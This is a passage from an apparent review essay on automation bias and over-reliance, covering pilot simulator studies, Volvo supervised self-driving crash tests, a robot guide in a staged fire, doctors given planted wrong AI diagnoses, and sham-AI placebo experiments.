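Mosier and colleagues also tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would make them more careful, and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other information. Feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may be inclined to both. Pilots also tended to remember cues that they expected but that had not been there, so researchers who ask overseers to explain a decision afterwards should be careful with the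 answers.

### Failing to look

A person who follows a computer's false instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. Designers can help in the first case by putting the evidence in front of the person, but this would not help someone who had already seen the evidence and dismissed it.

To separate the two explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported that one engine was on fire while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students had to choose which engine to turn off. They did this 18 times, with varying stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges, and with an airport either near or far away.

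Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, though some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

Skitka concluded that the people in her simulator had failed to look at the gauges. Her result also counts against her suggestion elsewhere that people defer to computers as authority figures, since deference should have affected the written choices too. But the students who answered the questionnaire did not have to operate a joystick or hurry. Their answers show that people can weigh the two sources sensibly when both are in front of them. Determining where people in the simulator were looking would require a record of their eye movements.

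Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also gives attention the central role. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same processes, which depend on the person, the situation and the automation together. Suppose a pilot is steering by hand while a computer monitors the engines. Steering needs her constant attention and the engines do not seem to, so she checks them less. As long as the computer is right, nothing prompts her to check more often. If it then misses a fault, she misses it too, which is an omission error. If it reports a fault that does not exist, she may act before checking, which is a commission error.

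This account explains why the monitors in the 1993 experiment did so well when they had nothing else to do, and why Skitka's students could know that the aid was fallible and still follow it. The students needed to look at the right gauge at the right moment, and knowing in general that the aid could fail did not make them do so.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka had tested several of these remedies on 144 students, with 48 working alone and 96 in crews of a pilot and a co-pilot. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. Adding a co-pilot did not significantly change either figure. However, the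 co-pilots were also solving multiplication problems, so the experiment did not test a second person who was free to watch.

Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid did not help, and neither did telling participants that they must verify each one. The word could not have prevented omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid announced something. Participants who were taught about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

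The review's conclusion therefore needs some qualification. Training did not prevent automation bias, since even the best-trained group followed 43% of the false instructions, but it reduced the number followed by about a third. A reduction of that size would be valuable in a real cockpit if it lasted.

### When not checking is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". In a 2000 passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argued that the word blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor design. Checking one thing takes attention away from another, so there is a best amount of checking, which may be small for a reliable machine. An overseer who checks exactly that much will still miss some failures.

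Suppose missing a failure is 50 times as bad as having to make a check, and a check always catches a failure. If the machine is right 95% of the time, skipping a check is on average 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 times as bad as making it, so checking is worthwhile. If the machine is right 99% of the time, skipping is only 0.5 times as bad, so checking is not worthwhile. The two options are equally bad when the machine is right 98% of the time.

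Suppose each check means a loss of 1 unit and each missed failure a loss of 50. Over 1,000 cases at 99% reliability, an overseer who checks everything loses 1,000 units and catches all ten failures, while one who checks nothing loses 500. The second overseer has made the better choice despite an over-reliance rate of 100%. Checking every case would be justified only if the loss from a missed failure were more than 100 times the loss from a check.

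A person monitoring a continuously changing display has to decide how often to look at it. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a person who glanced at it every 20 seconds would catch only about half of these events. If steering needed the rest of the person's attention, that could be the best schedule available, and missing half the events would not be evidence of bias.

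Whether Skitka's students were justified in not always checking the aid's instructions depends on how bad a mistake was compared with the effort of checking. About 6% of the instructions were false, so checking them all would be worthwhile if following a false one were more than about 17 times as bad as having to glance at the gauges. The students thought that about 18% were false, which lowers the threshold to about five and a half times. The experiment didn't assign a value to a glance or a mistake, so this calculation can't show whether the students were justified.

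The other measurements make it less plausible that the aided students were checking the gauges optimally. If they had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the unaided students, but Skitka found no significant difference in steering. The two groups also rated the experiment as equally difficult. The unaided students noticed 97% of the six critical events with the same gauges and joystick.

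*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also tried to answer the objection, by assigning penalties to the ways people could divide their attention in a flight simulation. When applied to earlier data, the model gave higher penalties to the way people monitored constant, highly reliable automation, which supports the charge of complacency. But the model's best strategy was the same at every level of reliability, whereas in the simple calculation above, reliability determines whether people should check at all. Whether researchers judge people complacent can therefore depend on which penalties the researchers include.

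In a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the label with two questions: whether people perceived the risk, and whether they tolerated it. Skitka's students did not, on average, underestimate how often the aid failed, so better information about its failure rate would probably not have made them check more. But someone who had never seen the aid fail might need that information.

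Before calling an overseer biased, an experimenter should therefore measure how often the machine fails and how often the overseer believes it fails. The experimenter also has to set the penalty for a missed failure and measure how much checking interferes with other work. Paying participants by a published scale would accomplish much of this, since they would know how much money each mistake loses them. The experiment must also record how often people check, because someone who checks at sensible intervals but is unlucky can miss as many failures as someone who never checks. A group working without the machine shows what people can catch on their own.

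### Fewer failures to learn from

As assistants become more capable, their overseers get less practice at recognising failures. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed 12 times in 67 minutes. At the same pace of work, an aid that was right 99.9% of the time would fail about once in 11 hours, so an overseer could work a full day without seeing a failure. Drivers who supervise a nearly perfect self-driving car have the same difficulty.

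Better performance also weakens the case for checking everything. If an aid is right 99.9% of the time, checking every case is worthwhile only when missing a failure is more than 1,000 times as bad as having to make a check. This may well be true of an aircraft engine, or of an AI system that can delete a company's records. The overseer then has good reason to check every case, but the habit is hard to keep up because almost every check will find nothing wrong.

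Planted errors could give overseers the practice they lack. The 1993 experiment gives some reason for optimism, because people caught more failures when the automation's performance kept changing. But planted errors take up overseers' time and prepare them only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

The kind of mistake an aid makes matters as well as the number. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) used a simulated drone task to examine how the error bias of an imperfect collision-avoidance aid, its lean towards false alarms or missed dangers, affects people's trust in it and dependence on it. The two kinds of error place different demands on an overseer. A false alarm at least prompts her to look, but she will catch a collision course the aid has missed only if she is already watching the sky.

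## Cars and robots with hidden operators

In Skitka's simulator, people who followed a false instruction had probably not looked at the gauges that contradicted it. Researchers from Volvo Cars tested whether paying attention is enough to keep an overseer safe, on a track near Gothenburg, Sweden. Their car drove itself almost perfectly, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. More than a quarter of the drivers who had to avoid an obstacle still hit it.

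### Simulating a self-driving car

In many road studies, the participant sits in what appears to be an automated car while a trained driver steers out of sight, for example from behind a partition or from a back seat with a second set of controls. Rydström, Pink and colleagues (2018) used test cars of this kind, built on the Volvo XC90, in *Human Expectations and Experiences of Autonomous Driving*.

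Driving suits the method because a person can already do it at full speed, which avoids the delays of the typed and spoken studies. A hidden driver can also handle traffic that the software of the time could not. Like other wizards, though, the driver will struggle to behave consistently or to imitate software's mistakes.

The Volvo experiments divided the work differently, with software driving the car and a person monitoring the driver. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), software steered an XC90 along the track and kept it at a constant distance behind a robot-controlled lead car. Two test leaders rode along, one of them as a backup safety driver. The other, the wizard, sat in the back seat, watched a video of the driver's face, timed glances away from the road and triggered warnings by hand. The drivers had been told in training that sensors and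 cameras did this job.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-analyses the same drives and describes the car itself as a Wizard-of-Oz set-up with a safety driver in the back. It is therefore unclear how much of the driving, if any, a person did. But the lead car repeated the same recorded route and speed for everyone and the obstacle was always in the same place, so the failure that drivers had to catch was as fixed as a scripted assistant's.

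### Three seconds to act

The participants were 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. Each supervised the car for about 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, and the participant had about three seconds before reaching it.

In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. The car braked for the obstacle by itself, so nobody could crash. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, one of them for nearly 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car began to brake.

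The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car neither braked nor warned them. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual on their responsibilities and the car's limitations. The other 60 had half an hour of training, in most cases between a day and two weeks before the drive. The training explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them.

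All 76 drivers got a warning on the instrument display if they looked away for too long, for instance for more than 3.4 seconds at once. Half of the trained drivers also got a warning if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
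| Training | Eyes on road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The groups were so small that training or a hands-on rule might have helped somewhat without the experiment detecting it, but neither came close to preventing the crashes.

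The reminders kept people looking ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 drivers watched the road continuously for the last two seconds, so at least 20 of the 21 who crashed were looking at the road when they did. In the groups that had to hold the wheel, seven of the nine who crashed had their hands on it.

Inattention still played a part. The obstacle was briefly visible 11 to 14 seconds before the car reached it, until the lead car hid it again. A driver who noticed it then would have had much longer to prepare. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not, although they were looking down the road towards it. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis by Tivesten and others, who found that 70% of those who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road over the whole half-hour.

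The experiments had no group that drove by hand, so they do not show how many of the crashes the automation caused. Even in an ordinary car, some people might have hit an object that appeared three seconds ahead. Comparing the supervised drivers with each other is more useful, since they differed sharply in what they expected the car to do.

### Waiting for the car to act

*What were they thinking?* (2018), by Pär Gustavsson and others, analyses interviews that Victor and colleagues held with the drivers after they encountered the obstacle. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' account of the results, 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, despite having been told about its limits. About three-quarters of them realised too late, or never, that they needed to do something. Of those who avoided the obstacle, 85% realised they needed to act, though some did so late.

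One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer, but "thought the car would steer away". Another trusted the car "because the car had acted error-free during the drive thus far". The half-hour of faultless driving seems to have influenced them more than the training did, much as constant reliability made the monitors complacent in the 1993 flight simulation.

Drivers also rated, from one to seven, how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues sorted them by their answers:

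| Trust in the car to handle the obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, that difference is about 16 metres. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

Drivers rated their trust after the event, which makes the ratings weaker evidence that trust caused the collisions. A driver who had just hit a garbage bag may have explained it by saying that she trusted the car, while one who had steered around it may have concluded that she never did. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. They also cite an experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, *Introduction matters* (2018), which manipulated trust and found more collisions when it was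 high. This makes it more likely that trust contributes to collisions, but it cannot be the only factor, because 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

These crashes differ from the errors in Skitka's simulator, where a student who looked at the right gauge learned at once whether the computer's instruction was false. A driver who sees a garbage bag in the road still does not know whether the car has detected it. She can wait to see whether the car brakes, but with three seconds available, waiting may use up the time she has to steer. Drivers have to watch the road, but a display that marked every object the car had detected might help them more than another reminder to do so, provided they could read it quickly enough.

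Alternatively, drivers can act without waiting for the car, but to do so they must believe that the car will not act. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on drivers at all or make it unmistakable to drivers that they are driving. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest designing for trust low enough that drivers respond but high enough that they do not switch the system off. Any such design has to work even after drivers have watched the car perform well for hours.

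An earlier mistake did not reliably change people's expectations. In the experiment with the manual, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may have recovered in that time, or that meeting one kind of failure does not prepare people for another. But if a driver did not correct the drift, the car eventually steered back by itself, which gave those drivers some reason to conclude that it would fix its own mistakes.

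### From the test car to real ones

Neither Volvo paper compares how people treat a simulated automated car with how they treat a real one. To do that, researchers would need to put both cars on the same road, give drivers the same instructions and measure how often they looked away, held the wheel and intervened. Victor and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the same results would appear in ordinary driving. The drivers knew they were in a study, with test leaders in the car and no other traffic, and the inflatable car did not look real. The sample may also have mattered, since people who work for Volvo may be more willing than most to trust a Volvo.

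The quality of the driving could bias results. Pipkorn and colleagues expect people to steer more often, and trust a car less, if it wanders in its lane or sometimes leaves it. A skilled hidden driver, or software tuned to one test track, makes few such errors. People may therefore trust a simulated car more than the cars on sale at the time, but their behavior may better predict how people will act once real cars drive that smoothly.

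Crash investigations offer a rough check on hidden-operator studies. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that numerous collisions have involved cars that were steering and controlling their own speed under a driver's supervision, and that investigators named over-reliance as a contributing factor. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the backup driver was watching television on her phone.

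These cases show that the problem occurs on real roads, but they cannot be used to check the 28% figure, because investigators study crashes and not the many drives on which a supervisor stepped in. The Uber driver was also more like the unreminded drivers in the first Volvo experiment, who looked away, than those who watched the obstacle and waited. Investigators need a recording of the driver's eyes to tell those two failures apart after a crash.

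### A guide robot in a staged fire

The Volvo drivers relied too much on a machine with a nearly perfect record. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly in front of them.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot. The robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The volunteers, mostly college students, came to an office building one at a time. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), the cover story was that they would follow the robot to a conference room, read an article and answer questions about it, and that the researchers were also testing how well the robot could guide people.

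The robot led half of the 26 people in the main experiment efficiently to the conference room, but it first led the other half into the wrong room and circled twice. While the participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a real alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in, which was in the other direction.

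All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it blunder. Those 13 matter most, but they are a small sample. If one in five people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about 5% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most people would follow the robot, but weak evidence that nearly everyone would.

These 26 people also may not have over-relied on the robot. It pointed them to an exit, so its instruction was not clearly wrong, and a robot programmed with the building's layout might direct people away from the main entrance for a reason. If they made a mistake, it was ignoring the robot's record.

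Robinette's team then tried variations on another 16 people. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, it stayed still. The clearest test of over-reliance was a version in which the robot directed people to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most did not leave by the safe way they had come in, but this version had six participants, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers. Across all the versions, Robinette told R&D World (2016), 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more and three used the marked exit.

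### Why people followed it

Robinette's team suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under the pressure of an emergency. Several participants explained their choice by citing the lit sign that identified it as an emergency guide. On this account, the label influenced people more than what they had seen the robot do. A label also affected behaviour in the travel-assistant study, where people who had read a warm description cooperated more, although they did not believe they were in an emergency.

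The participants may instead have been deferring to the experimenters' authority. They had agreed to follow a robot for a university study whose stated purposes included testing its guidance. When the alarm sounded, they may have thought the study required them to follow the robot. An experiment with a human guide, or with an unlabelled robot, would help to distinguish these explanations. The Christian Science Monitor assumed in its headline that people trust robots more than humans, but this experiment could not show that because no participant had a human to follow.

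Participants may also have doubted that there was a fire. According to Wagner's slides, they gave the emergency low ratings for realism, although their ratings of their own confusion changed noticeably. Someone who believes the smoke is harmless loses nothing by going where the robot points, and might be curious to see where it leads.

However, disbelief alone does not explain why people followed the physical robot. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to let a robot guide them. Nobody at a computer screen is in danger either, yet according to Georgia Tech, participants in simulation research of this kind did not trust a robot that had previously made mistakes. If people followed the physical robot only because they thought the danger was fake,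 they should have followed the virtual one just as readily.

Attention may explain part of the difference. Wagner notes that few participants in the building noticed the exit sign and that they focused on the robot. The robot was bright, close and moving, and the smoke made other things harder to see. These participants resemble Skitka's students more than the Volvo drivers, because they did not take in the available evidence against the machine's advice.

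The robot in Robinette's study might have had less influence if other people had been present. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) simulated an evacuation in which a crowd of animated figures went one way while a robot pointed another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation. Robinette's participants had neither a crowd nor an explanation, so the robot was the most obvious source of advice.

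Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) later ran an experiment outside the laboratory. According to Wagner's summary, they sent a robot to ask students to let it through a secure door, soon after the students had received a security warning. The students did not know they were in an experiment, so they could not have been trying to please an experimenter or relying on one to keep them safe. When the robot had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had still let it in. Opening a door for a robot is different from following one through smoke, but the result is evidence that over-reliance on robots is not just a product of the laboratory.

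### What physical risk adds

A screen study can reproduce a machine's errors and measure whether people accept them, but the state people are in when they decide is harder to reproduce. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), argues that people in emergencies tend to be tense, confused and easily influenced, and that they react to a robot without considering how well it performs. He concludes that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, and wants experiments with real robots to back up simulations.

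Before the fire experiment, his own group tested whether people could understand directions from virtual robots, robots on video and physical robots, and found consistent results across all three. Screen studies were thus a good guide to whether people understood the robot but, judging by the maze and fire experiments, not to whether they would follow it after a mistake. The comparison between those two experiments is imperfect because the online volunteers and the Georgia Tech students also differed in pay and in what they had agreed to do.

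Physical settings also impose deadlines that nobody can extend. An office worker who is unsure about an assistant's answer can return to it later, but a driver at 70 km/h covers almost 20 metres for every second she hesitates, so doing nothing is also a decision. The Volvo drivers relied on the car by keeping still, whereas relying on an assistant on a screen usually means clicking to accept its output.

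Danger also gives people a reason to check the system. Drivers want to avoid hitting a stationary car without being paid to. If people over-rely on the system even then, low stakes are a less convincing explanation for over-reliance.

Experimenters can stage a hazard but cannot ethically put participants in much real danger, and participants know this. Some of the Volvo drivers who hit the garbage bag said that it would probably not have been dangerous in a controlled test. Two said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene. Their crashes count as over-reliance in the results, but they may have been relying on Volvo's safety precautions as much as on the car.

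## Doctors given advice labelled as coming from an AI

Nobody could tell how much of the guide robot's influence in the staged fire came from its sign. The effect of a label is easier to test with written advice, because experimenters can change the adviser's name and nothing else. In several experiments on medical advice, the "AI" was little more than a label on suggestions that people had written or fixed beforehand. Experimenters in medicine can also recruit participants whose job is to judge the kind of evidence they are shown.

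### CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 265 physicians in the United States and Canada to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Of these physicians, 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short clinical history and with advice that included a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts produced all the advice. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and plausible but wrong advice on two.

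Some physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both sources as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field".

Accuracy was 40.10% higher with right advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and 37.53% higher among the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues also report how many physicians accepted both wrong diagnoses and how many rejected both, from which the average accuracy under wrong advice follows. If the reported gaps are percentage points, accuracy under right advice follows too:

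| | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Accepted both wrong diagnoses | Rejected both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | about 90% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Other physicians | about 75% | 38% | 42% | 17% |

Over-reliance was therefore about 50% among radiologists and 62% among the others. The physicians' diagnoses may have been worse than the table suggests, because the researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead.

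The label on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from CHEST-AI, but they were about as likely to be misled by it under either label.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that a proposed diagnosis anchors the reader, who then looks for features that fit it. Wrong advice caused many errors in two cases where the disease was behind the heart or at the tips of the lungs, places doctors often overlook. A doctor who has read a convincing explanation for a patient's symptoms has less reason to search there. A colleague's advice can divert attention as easily as a computer's, which would explain why the label mattered so little.

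The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the accepted errors may be mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. They worked online for 10 to 15 minutes for entry in a raffle, and each saw only two wrong diagnoses. The experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label.

### Mammograms with a purported AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. A purported AI system suggested a category for each. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the system's interface also displayed a heatmap of the image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

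| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were wrong more often than right in those cases.

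At these rates, the inexperienced group would have been right on about 62% of the 40 test mammograms, the middle group on 64% and the very experienced group on 71%. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so someone who copied every one would have beaten the averages of the two less experienced groups, which included 22 of the 27 radiologists. The less experienced readers overruled many correct suggestions but seldom overruled the system when it was wrong.

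These figures don't exactly measure over-reliance, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong BI-RADS category. The 12 mammograms might also have been hard to classify without any suggestion. The paper attributes the errors to automation bias, but every suggestion was labelled as coming from an AI, so there was no comparison with advice labelled as human. Given the results of the experiment with Dr. Johnson, it is quite possible that the same radiologists would have followed a colleague's suggestions just as much.

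In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI annotations changed the judgement of inexperienced readers. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI annotations, some of which marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers correctly rated the scans with false annotations as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the annotations, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

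Experience may protect less well against omission errors, because nothing prompts even an expert to look for what the AI missed, as with the dangers the drone aid missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

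Sánchez cautions that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The high error rate certainly inflates the number of mistakes, but not necessarily the share of wrong suggestions that people follow, because radiologists, like pilots, may check less when errors are rare.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

By 2025, researchers could use advice from a real AI instead of inventing it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences used recommendations from ChatGPT-4o in their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult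 or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations and use conventional sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis, nine for a reasonable alternative, and fewer for other plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

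Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If those averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss averaged about 28 points on the altered ones. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger for those who read the bad advice.

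Only part of that loss is harm done by the errors, because the comparison group had good advice. A physician who spotted an error and discarded the recommendation would still have been at a disadvantage. A third group with no advice would show how far the errors pushed physicians below their unaided level. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, which suggests that losing good advice may not explain much of the loss. But those physicians had to prompt the model themselves, and the cases were different.

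The errors still got through in the Lahore trial, even though every participant had been trained and the advice was optional. As Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether training helped, because it had no untrained group. Gaube and colleagues had proposed that doctors might rely less on advice they had to ask for, since they would form their own view first. That proposal remains untested, because the trial had no group that received advice automatically.

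The same group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 72 trained physicians to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 either alone or with two warnings. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. One warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

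The traffic light probably did more than encourage physicians to think. It also showed which cases three other models had flagged as doubtful, so a physician could improve her score by trusting the light instead of examining the patient's symptoms. Planted errors may also make this method look more effective than it is. Other models have no particular tendency to share an error that a researcher inserts into ChatGPT's answer, but models trained on similar material may well make the same natural mistake, and the light would then be green. Because the trial tested the two warnings together, it can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

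In ordinary clinical work, a model's influence can be much harder to see. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of physicians without it, and the paper treats this as evidence that they had not simply copied the model's conclusions. That is reassuring about copying, but notes can also look alike because the model and the physician would have agreed anyway. Without planted errors, researchers cannot count how many bad suggestions a physician would have let through.

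### What the name of the source changes

Patients react to an AI label more clearly than doctors do, at least in what they say. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) showed members of the public four short exchanges in which someone asked a medical question, such as how to stop smoking, and received an answer. Everyone read the same text, but each group was told that the answers came from a different source: a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. The third description was closest to the truth, since the researchers had generated the answers with ChatGPT 3.5 and a physician had edited them.

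In the first study, 1,050 participants rated the physician's answers as more reliable and more empathetic than the AI's, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations each. Adding a physician to the AI did not improve the ratings. Participants found answers from the physician, the AI, and the AI with a physician equally easy to understand. The second study, with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom, found the same pattern, and participants were also less willing to follow advice that involved an AI.

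At the end, the second group could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the answers. The AI label had no significant effect on this: 19.3% saved the link to the physician's service, 18.5% to the AI's and 22.9% to the combined one. Saving a link is very different from taking medical advice, but it was the only action participants took, and it showed no sign of the distrust in their ratings. The radiologists had likewise rated CHEST-AI's advice lower but still followed it.

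The label can also lower people's opinion of a human. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults were less willing to make an appointment with a physician described as using AI. Average willingness was 3.61 points when the description did not mention AI, 3.32 when it mentioned AI for administration and 3.16 when it mentioned AI for diagnosis.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people considered advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI, but that whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. An "AI-generated" label may therefore fail to make people careful when they most need to be, because it does least to make them doubt errors that sound right.

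### Help from an AI that does not exist

Sham-AI studies give participants no advice. Researchers tell them that an AI is helping when no such system exists, just as patients in a drug trial may take a placebo. Any change must then come from what participants believe, or from some other effect of being told they have help.

In the second experiment in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), 75 people unscrambled words in two rounds of 40 puzzles. In one round, they believed that an AI was reading their stress from a webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit them, but nothing was adjusting it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24.5 with it and 24.3 without it. Afterwards, they still believed they had done better with the AI.

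People predicted their score with the imaginary AI almost exactly, but underestimated how many puzzles they could solve alone. A study that asked them afterwards how much the AI had helped would therefore have credited it with about three puzzles they would have solved without it.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, found a tiny improvement in performance. Sixty-four people wore electrodes and identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. When they believed an AI was adjusting the pace, they answered in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 otherwise, and were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.4%. Practice made a bigger difference, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds between the first half and the second.

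Kloft and colleagues told about half the participants that the AI was unreliable and would make their performance worse. These participants still expected to do better with it, and the description did not change the results. In an online follow-up, some participants had to correctly answer questions about the negative description before continuing. They no longer expected to give more correct answers with the AI, but still expected to be faster. Evidently, a strong prior belief that AI helps can weaken the effect of warnings about its limits.

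It is less certain that belief in the AI caused the improvement in speed. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in it, while 27 had partly believed and 10 had not believed at all. The effect was no larger among believers. People may have reported their beliefs inaccurately once they had heard the truth, or they may have tried a little harder when they thought a machine was monitoring their stress and their answers.

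### A comparison group that knows the truth

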